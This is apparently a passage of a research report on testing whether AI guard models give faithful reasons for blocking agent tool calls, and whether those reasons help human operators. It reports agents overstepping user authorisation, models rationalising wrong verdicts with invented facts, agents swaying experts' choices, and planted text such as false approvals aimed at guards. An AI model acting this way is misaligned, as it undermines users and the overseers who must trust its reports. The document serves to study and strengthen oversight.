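If each condition is scored as 1 when it holds and 0 when it doesn't, the result is their product:

faithful = consistency of original × consistency of altered output × causal influence

The researchers scored only cases where the inserted argument opposed the model's original stance, because a model that already agreed with the argument could give the same answer whether or not the argument influenced it.

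For the email, the tester might insert "Ruiz is a contractor on the project, so he may receive the summary". If the guard then allows the email, the inserted sentence influenced the verdict. If it continues with "the recipient is not authorised" and blocks the email without addressing the sentence, its output is inconsistent.

Across twelve open models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful by this definition. The share of faithful outputs ranged from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and larger models weren't consistently better. By subject, the share was lowest on code (24.2%) and mathematics (28.1%) and highest on legal decisions (70.2%), which are probably closer to a guard's task than code or mathematics.

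Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as a model dropping the flawed argument without explaining why, so the 49.7% doesn't mean that the reasoning had no effect half the time. Under the definition, a model that spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its first answer passes both consistency conditions but fails the one for causal influence. An operator would want a guard to reject a bad argument in this way, so a tester should count explained corrections separately.

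In two model families, adding reinforcement learning after training on worked examples lowered the faithful share, from 60.1% to 46.3% in one and from 61.4% to 50.9% in the other. Han and colleagues suggest that the cause is the rewards, which mainly score the format and the final answer. StepGuard's reward also doesn't score whether the reasoning is faithful, but nobody has run this test on StepGuard.

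The test also requires access to the model's reasoning, which providers of closed models often don't let anyone edit. When Han and colleagues supplied the argument in a conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's words. A company whose guard runs on a closed model may therefore be unable to use this test.

### Forcing the verdict and asking for a reason

The opposite experiment fixes the verdict and lets the model write the reason. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) did this with LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion model, which starts with blanks and can fill them in any order, whereas most language models write from left to right. The model had to decide whether evidence supported or refuted a claim and justify its verdict.

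When Devasier forced a wrong verdict, the model's justification contradicted that verdict and supported the correct one in 44% of cases. In the other 56%, the model rationalised the wrong verdict. It used faulty logic in 37% of all cases and invented facts in 13%, and the remaining 6% fell into neither group. Another language model classified the justifications.

Devasier then gave the model the justifications from that experiment, with telltale words such as "true" and "false" hidden, and asked for only a verdict. The model was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people. It was right on 17.2% of the supported claims and 73.4% of the refuted ones. These figures imply that about 71% of the claims were refuted, so the bad justifications misled the model into doing worse than if it had always answered "refuted".

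The model normally settled on its verdict within the first few steps, long before it finished the justification, but the justification could still change the verdict. When Devasier kept the verdict blank until 90% of the justification was complete, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9%, often because the model switched from the right verdict to a wrong one. So an early decision doesn't prove that later reasoning has no effect.

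The results come from one run of one model, and guards that write from left to right may behave differently. But the forced-verdict test is easy to adapt. A tester can make a guard begin its answer with "block" for a set of harmless calls and read the reasons that follow. If those reasons are often convincing, then a convincing reason for a real block is weak evidence that the block was right or that the reason drove it.

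### Replacing the cited rule

Some guards receive a written policy and cite a clause when they block a call. The legal study by Sadhu and colleagues shows a way to test them. The researchers asked seven open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to decide cases and name the legal authority they relied on. They then kept the facts the same and replaced the authority. For example, a model might first decide whether a prison violated a detainee's right to private life under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, and then whether, on the same facts, the prison violated Article 3, which prohibits torture.

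The models' instructions required them to name the right authority, and they did so in 66.7% to 100% of their answers. Their verdicts changed with the authority 30.0% to 76.7% of the time on European human rights cases and US Supreme Court cases, and 43.3% to 50.0% of the time on confidentiality agreements.

Those rates are hard to interpret alone, because two articles can lead to the same verdict. The researchers therefore repeated the test on cases where exactly one of the two articles had been violated, so that a model applying both correctly would always change its verdict. The table gives the percentage of human rights cases in which each of five models did so, along with two controls:

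| Model | Other article | Other article, right answers differ | Same question reworded | Placeholder with no legal standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 | 48.1 | 13.8 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0 | 51.9 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6 | 53.3 | 23.3 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7 | 21.4 | 14.8 | 17.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7 | 43.3 | 16.7 | 10.0 |

Even when the right answer changed, the models changed their verdict only 21% to 53% of the time. Some of these failures may be ordinary mistakes. A model that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors on the original and changed versions of a case, would change its verdict in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of these cases, because getting both versions wrong also changes the verdict. All five models fell below that, but Llama-3-8B, which had the lowest rate, was right on only 48% of the original cases. Each figure comes from at most 30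 cases, so most differences between the models could be due to chance.

The placeholder is a weaker control than the reworded question. Nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist, so a model that switches to "no violation" may be reasoning correctly.

In a further test, the researchers replaced only the name of a precedent with "Doe v. Roe", and the models changed their answer in 0% to 21.7% of cases. Sadhu and colleagues point out that the name may have been redundant rather than ignored, because the rest of the excerpt could be enough to identify the right answer, which is the same problem that an overdetermined block poses.

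A guard's policy allows cleaner edits than the law does, because the tester can rewrite it. Suppose the guard blocks the email and cites clause 4.2, on confidential material:

- **Renumber the clause as 7.1.** The verdict should stay the same, and the citation should change to 7.1.
- **Keep the number but replace the text with an unrelated rule.** If the guard still cites clause 4.2 for confidential material, it isn't using the policy's text.
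- **Rewrite the clause to permit this email.** If the guard still blocks the email, either another rule forbids it or the guard relies on habits from its training. The tester can rule out the former by making the rest of the policy permissive too.

Sadhu and colleagues also added a fake "registry note" to the facts, instructing the models to find a violation. The output matched the instruction in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, which the researchers treat as their most consistent warning. But half the sampled cases did involve a violation, so many outputs would have matched without the note. The note changed a model's own verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, still a high rate for a planted sentence. An attacker could try the same thing on a guard with a web page stating that the compliance team has approved the recipient. A tester should therefore include false approvals among the planted cues.

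### Reading the verdict inside the model

Developers with access to a guard's internal numbers can look for the verdict before the guard writes it. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) traced safety verdicts in three models that process both images and text. The models answered only yes or no, without a written reason, and handled no tool calls.

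The researchers built pairs of inputs, each combining an image and a prompt, in which a small change made a safe combination unsafe. With a photo of a railing at the edge of a drop, for example, "Can I stand behind the railing?" is safe and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" is not. Only the prompt changed in 57 pairs, and only the image changed in the other 60.

A language model processes its input in a series of layers. Using a method called activation patching, the researchers ran both versions of a pair, copied the internal numbers for one part of the input from one run into the other at a single layer, and measured how far the verdict moved. In early layers, copying the numbers for the changed word or image region moved the verdict. In later layers, copying the numbers at the last position of the input moved it instead. In Gemma-3-12B, which has 48 layers, this change happened at about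 layer 26. These experiments used only pairs that the model had judged correctly, between 15 and 36 for each model and type of pair.

A simple score calculated from the numbers at the last position also predicted the model's own verdict, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.995 at the layer where that position took over. AUC is the chance that an input the model judged safe scores higher than one it judged unsafe, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score was worse at predicting the correct answers for the image pairs, with an AUC of only 0.75 to 0.82. It shows what the model is about to answer, even when that answer is wrong.

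When a guard writes a reason, a developer could take this reading after the guard has received the session and before it writes anything. If the reading already predicts the block, the reason may only be justifying a decision already made. This isn't proof, because Devasier's model settled on a verdict early and later changed it. The developer would also have to alter the reasoning and check whether the guard still gives the predicted verdict.

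Patching could complement the test that edits a cited fact. The developer would run the guard once with a team address and once with Ruiz's, then copy the internal numbers for the team address into the run with Ruiz's. If the guard then allows the call, its verdict can depend on how it represents the address. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues caution that a successful patch doesn't show that those numbers were necessary, and that a failed one doesn't rule out that the information is spread over several positions.

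Sadhu and colleagues took readings at the end of each sentence while their models reasoned about the legal cases. They looked for the earliest sentence after which the predicted verdict stayed the same. In the human rights cases, the predicted verdict never settled before the model had named the article. However, the models usually repeated the article's name in their opening sentence, and the method took no reading before that sentence ended. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method might have produced this result whatever the models were doing.

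### Checking the reason against the record

A written reason can help an operator even if nobody knows whether it drove the verdict, because the operator can still check its claims. In one of StepGuard's test cases, a user asked an agent to read a tweet. The tweet contained an instruction to block several shopping and payment sites, and the agent proposed a network policy that would do so. StepGuard's analysis contained three claims: the user had asked only to read the tweet, the instruction came from the tweet, and the policy would block major sites. An operator can check each one against the session in under a minute. If all three are true, they are good grounds for upholding the block, even if something else led the guard to it.

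Checking also exposes invented facts. In one of Devasier's examples, the model rejected a true claim about Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court, saying the date was wrong, although the evidence contained no dates. Faulty logic is harder to catch because the stated fact can match the evidence even when the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In another example, the evidence stated that a dispute had never been on a United Nations agenda, and the model concluded that the UN had removed it.

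This kind of check can't find what the reason leaves out. For example, StepGuard approved a session in which an agent submitted academic work under another person's identity. Its analysis focused on the absence of prompt injection, data leaks and system damage, so an operator who checked only those points would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the stated facts and looking for missing ones may be enough to decide whether to uphold or override one block. It isn't enough to correct the guard, because rewriting clause 4.2 won't help if the tool's name triggered the block. Until a guard has passed tests like these, a block message is more accurate if it introduces the reason with "the guard's written reason was" rather than "the guard blocked this email because".

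## Testing whether explanations improve the operator's decisions

An operator who receives a faithful explanation of a block can still make the wrong choice if they skim it, misread it or trust the guard too much. Only experiments with people can show whether explanations help. Most of the evidence so far comes from related situations, such as approving an agent's commands or taking advice from an AI system. Anthropic's Claude Code has the best-documented guard in everyday use.

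### How Claude Code's auto mode blocks a call

By default, Claude Code used to ask the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests, and over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode replaces most requests with a guard. In August 2026, it became the default for new sessions on several individual and team plans.

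Some calls skip the guard, including file reads, file searches and edits inside the project's directory. Shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools such as email go to a language model, which checks them in two stages. In the first, the model is told to lean towards blocking and answers only yes or no. If it flags the call, it reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

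Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real calls by its employees and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most mistaken blocks but increases the number of dangerous actions that get through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

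After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to continue. If the guard blocks three calls in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The operator is then usually the developer who set the task, so they already know what they wanted, while the operator of the email guard would have to ask.

The guard reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's comments so that the agent can't argue for its actions, and removes tool results so that text planted in a web page can't influence the verdict. A faithful reason from this guard for blocking the email to Ruiz could therefore be that the user never named this recipient, but it couldn't be anything about the web page or the report.

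The stated reason can also explain only part of the process, because the first stage gives no reason. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer who said that when the guard stopped him, "it made sense and explained why". This praise from one customer, on the vendor's own blog, shows that the reason was plausible but not that it was faithful.

### Why most blocks may be mistakes

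A guard that blocks only one harmless call in 250 can still be wrong about most of the calls it blocks, because harmless calls are far more common than harmful ones. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 calls are harmful, and the guard blocks 83% of those, or about 8. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless calls, or about 40. About 40 of the 48 blocks, or five in six, are therefore mistakes.

The result depends heavily on the assumed number of harmful calls:

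| Harmful calls in 10,000 | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful calls blocked | Mistaken share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.8 | 98% |
| 10 | 40 | 8 | 83% |
| 100 | 40 | 83 | 32% |

An operator who knew that five in six blocks were mistaken might start overriding all of them. That would release the 40 harmless calls and the 8 harmful ones. The guard already misses the other two harmful calls, so all 10 would run, as they would without a guard. Upholding every block would stop the 8 harmful calls, but also the 40 harmless ones.

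If each mistaken block wastes 15 minutes of work, upholding every block wastes 10 hours. Overriding every block wastes less time only if a harmful call takes less than 75 minutes to fix, on average. Deleting a production database or leaking a confidential report would do far more harm than that, so an operator who can't tell mistaken blocks from correct ones should usually uphold them all.

A useful explanation has to help the operator do better than that. Let m be the share of mistaken blocks that the operator overrides, c the share of correct blocks that they override, and H the cost of one harmful call, counted in mistaken blocks. Then:

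saving compared with upholding everything = 40 × m − 8 × c × H

Suppose a guardrail makes 40 mistaken blocks and 8 correct ones, and an operator overrides 70% of the mistaken blocks and 20% of the correct ones. If a harmful call does as much harm as 10 mistaken blocks, the overrides have a net benefit of 28 − 16 = 12. If it does as much harm as 100, the result is 28 − 160 = −132, which is much worse than upholding every block. In that case, the operator has to override mistaken blocks at more than 20 times the rate of correct ones for reviewing to be better than upholding them all.

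These figures cover all blocks, and the mix of correct and mistaken blocks that reaches a person may be different. Anthropic reports that after a mistaken block the agent usually finds another way to continue, so the user never sees many of these mistakes. An agent that abandons a harmful action also produces no alert.

In most of the guard's misses that Anthropic examined, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it took "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a shared code repository. Mistaken blocks could involve the opposite error, where the model overlooks permission the user did give, because the guard's instructions treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised. An explanation that quotes the user's words and names the permission that seems to be missing would therefore let the developer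 quickly decide whether the user had authorised the action.

### How often people stop a dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the guard with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed.

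The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The guard blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only one of them stopped the command, and the rest follows by subtraction:

| | Guard blocked | Guard allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

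Adding the testers' rejections to the guard's blocks would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the guard blocked but only 5% of those it wrongly allowed.

Reviewing many prompts seemed to make people less careful. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker or less careful from the start.

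Anthropic was testing its own product. The published comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a guard that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers also weren't protecting their own projects, and they might have read the prompts more closely if they had been.

In real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. A perfect reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless, so this rate doesn't prove that they are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more revealing. People can evidently be critical when a request describes a whole piece of work, although plans may just give them more to disagree with.

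Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A language model rated the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, so differences in their work could account for some of the gap.

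Reviewing a block is a different task from approving a prompt. A prompt usually interrupts ordinary work, and agreeing is the quickest way to get back to it. A block comes with a verdict that something is wrong, and leaving it in place requires no action. Harmful calls are also much more common among blocked calls than among all calls. With 10 harmful calls in 10,000, one blocked call in six is harmful. We therefore can't infer from the 13.6% how many harmful calls an operator would release after the guard had blocked them.

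Sending people too many decisions is dangerous. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that running commands inside a restricted environment reduced permission prompts by 84%. It also points out that someone without a technical background shouldn't have to judge a complicated shell command. For that person, a faithful explanation in technical terms might be no more useful than a refusal with no explanation.

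### When persuasive arguments displace judgement

A guard's written reason is an argument for its verdict, and a well-made argument can change an expert's mind even if neither side has the better case. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 50 professional analysts worked with Claude Code. They chose the agent's favoured option 86% of the time.

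The analysts had to evaluate an advice programme for farms in a fictional cooperative. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes choices such as whether to measure the crop per hectare or per dollar spent. Both options were defensible each time, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, reports that the agents weren't allowed to misrepresent the data and had to change position if the evidence went against them.

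Without the agents' influence, the analysts would have agreed with them about half the time. Agreement ranged from 81% on which farms to include to 92% on how to measure productivity, according to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*.

Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it argued for the other option, and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Asking operators for their own view before they see the guard's reason may help, but many could still abandon a sound first judgement.

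In their written explanations, 77% of the analysts repeated at least one argument that the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned that it came from the AI. In a survey afterwards, 52% said that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's. When an auditor reads an operator's reason for upholding a block, the operator may likewise be repeating the guard's reason.

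The agents had less influence on the final recommendation than on the choices of method. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 18 percentage points, compared with about 72 for the choices of method. It is also uncertain, because TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* gives a p-value of 0.037 before adjustment for the participants' characteristics and 0.069 in the main analysis.

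The researchers suggest that the final recommendation depended more on the calculated results and a threshold set for the programme. If so, an operator with a fact to check may be harder to sway than one with only an argument. But the results weren't independent of the agents, which had already influenced the choices behind the calculations.

The experiment measured the agents' influence on experts' choices between two reasonable options, so it doesn't show whether an agent can lead an operator into a mistake, such as releasing a confidential report to a stranger. The researchers tested one task with one model, and they made the agents' preferences stronger than usual to measure their effect, so an ordinary guard might persuade operators less. Still, the agents changed experts' decisions without saying anything false about the data, so checking that each statement in a written reason is true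 won't remove this kind of influence.

### Explanations and overreliance

Explanations can increase overreliance, which means following a system when it is wrong. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, gave people advice from an AI system that was about as accurate as they were. The advice improved their decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was right.

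*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) describes conditions in which explanations do help. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. The difficulty of the maze, the effort needed to follow the explanation and the money at stake all affected how often people followed wrong advice. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. For the blocked email, the operator could check a link to the line with Ruiz's address in seconds. A paragraph about the risk of data theft might take longer to check, so the operator might accept it without checking.

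More recent work shows that the effect can be strong even without an explanation. TecnoAndroid reports that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people, who answered difficult questions and could always say that they didn't know. When participants received deliberately wrong AI suggestions, they chose that option far less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of its level without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

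Experts can also make the opposite mistake. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists received predictions from a system that outperformed two-thirds of them. On average, their performance didn't improve, because they didn't know when to defer to the system and often overrode its confident predictions. The Transmitter summarises another study, in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer assistance. The six most skilled readers were worse at detecting difficult cancers with it.

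These studies show why a trial needs both correct and mistaken blocks, although none of the participants were reviewing a guard's blocks. An explanation that made operators override every block would look like a success in a trial with only mistaken blocks, as would one that made them uphold every block in a trial with only correct ones.

### Designing a trial for blocked calls

The trial would pair both correct and mistaken blocks with a faithful explanation, an unfaithful one or none. The researchers would need a guard whose reasons for blocking they know for certain, such as one with a few written rules. With a language-model guard, they would first have to establish why it blocked each call.

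Take a guard that blocks email to any domain outside a permitted list and checks nothing else. The three messages about the email to Ruiz could be:

| Condition | Message |
|---|---|
| Faithful | The guard blocked this email because the recipient's domain is not on the permitted list. |
| Unfaithful | The guard blocked this email because its body contains text from a confidential report. |
| None | The guard blocked this email. |

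The unfaithful message cites a true fact that played no part in the verdict. An invented fact would be a weaker test, because an operator could spot it by checking the session. Before the trial, a separate group should rate how convincing the messages are, so that researchers can pair faithful and unfaithful messages that are similarly convincing. Every operator should be able to open the same session, including the user's request and the sources. Otherwise, one group might do better only because it had more information.

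Whether the block is correct depends on a fact the guard has no access to. In one version of the email, a project directory lists Ruiz as a contractor who may receive the report, but in the other it doesn't list him. The guard blocks both emails with the same message, so its wording doesn't reveal the right answer, unlike the highlights in Jacovi and Goldberg's imagined system.

Here the faithful message happens to mention the recipient, which is what the operator needs to check. If that were true of every block, the trial would measure the effect of mentioning the useful fact, not the effect of faithfulness. The trial should therefore include some blocks where the unfaithful message mentions what the operator needs to check. For example, the same guard might block a report to an approved contractor because the contractor's domain is missing from the list, when the operator only needs to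 check whether the owner has cleared the report for release. The unfaithful message about confidential text would be more useful for that decision. The researchers should report the results for these blocks separately.

Each operator should receive only one kind of message throughout the study, because someone who noticed a false explanation might distrust the true ones that followed. The operators should also be people who do this sort of work, and part of their pay should depend on making the right decisions.

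Operators may adapt to how often the guard is wrong, so a realistic session would keep the proportion of mistaken blocks at the five in six calculated earlier. Each operator would see 60 blocks, 50 mistaken and 10 correct. With 100 operators receiving each kind of message, the trial would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 12 percentage points between two groups in the main outcome, assuming that answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If the correlation were stronger, the trial would need more operators, and adding more blocks per person would help less.

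### Measuring the result

The main outcome is the override rate on mistaken blocks (m) minus the override rate on correct blocks (c). It is 100 points for an operator who gets every decision right, and zero for one who upholds everything, overrides everything or decides by tossing a coin. If an explanation raises both rates by 20 points, the outcome doesn't change, because operators have become more lenient but no better at telling mistaken blocks from correct ones.

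The trial results below are invented. The last column uses the earlier formula, with 40 mistaken blocks, 8 correct blocks, and one harmful call weighted the same as 10 mistaken blocks.

| Message | Mistaken blocks overridden | Correct blocks overridden | Difference | Saving compared with upholding everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | 20 points | −4 |
| Unfaithful | 35% | 20% | 15 points | −2 |
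| Faithful | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 12 |

Comparing the faithful group with the unfaithful one gives the effect of faithfulness, which is 35 points here. Comparing the unfaithful group with the group that got no explanation gives the effect of a convincing but false reason. In this example, such a reason makes operators uphold more blocks of both kinds and leaves them slightly worse at distinguishing the two.

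The researchers should report the override rates for mistaken and correct blocks, as well as the difference between them. The operators without an explanation could distinguish the two to some extent, but they would have done better to uphold every block. A difference of 50 points could come from one operator who overrides half the mistaken blocks and no correct ones, or from another who overrides all the mistaken blocks and half the correct ones. If a harmful call does as much harm as 100 mistaken blocks, the first operator's overrides prevent harm equal to 20 mistaken blocks, while the second's cause net harm equal to 360.

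The calculation should also include the operator's time. At 15 minutes per mistaken block, the faithful explanation's saving of 12 is worth three hours. If reading and checking it takes two minutes longer than upholding the block, 48 blocks take an extra 96 minutes, which is more than half of that saving. The trial should record how long each decision takes and whether the operator opened the sources. A shorter message might do better overall than the full decision record, even if operators make slightly more mistakes with it.

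To measure fatigue, the researchers should present the blocks in a random order and compare each operator's decisions on the first 20 with those on the last 20. This would follow the same people over time, which Anthropic's study of testers couldn't do. An explanation might work well at first and lose its effect once operators stop reading it. Override rates would show whether tired operators uphold everything, perhaps because that takes no effort, or override everything, perhaps because most blocks have turned out to be mistakes.

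Besides upholding or overriding a block, an operator can correct the guard. To test whether an explanation would help with that, the trial can ask the operator to predict the guard's verdict on a slightly different call. For the blocked email, it could ask whether the guard would have allowed the same summary to go to an address on the permitted list. Running the guard shows that it would. An operator who read the unfaithful message would probably say no, because the email would still contain confidential text. Faithfulness may matter more for this prediction than for the decision about a single email, which an operator can sometimes get right with the help of any relevant fact.

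Operators may not accurately report whether an explanation helped them, so asking them can't replace these measurements. Few of the analysts credited the AI agent with arguments they had taken from it. The Transmitter describes a similar result, in which manipulated prices in property listings influenced estate agents as much as students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it. The evidence that PROVEX is useful is informal approval from colleagues, which has the same weakness.
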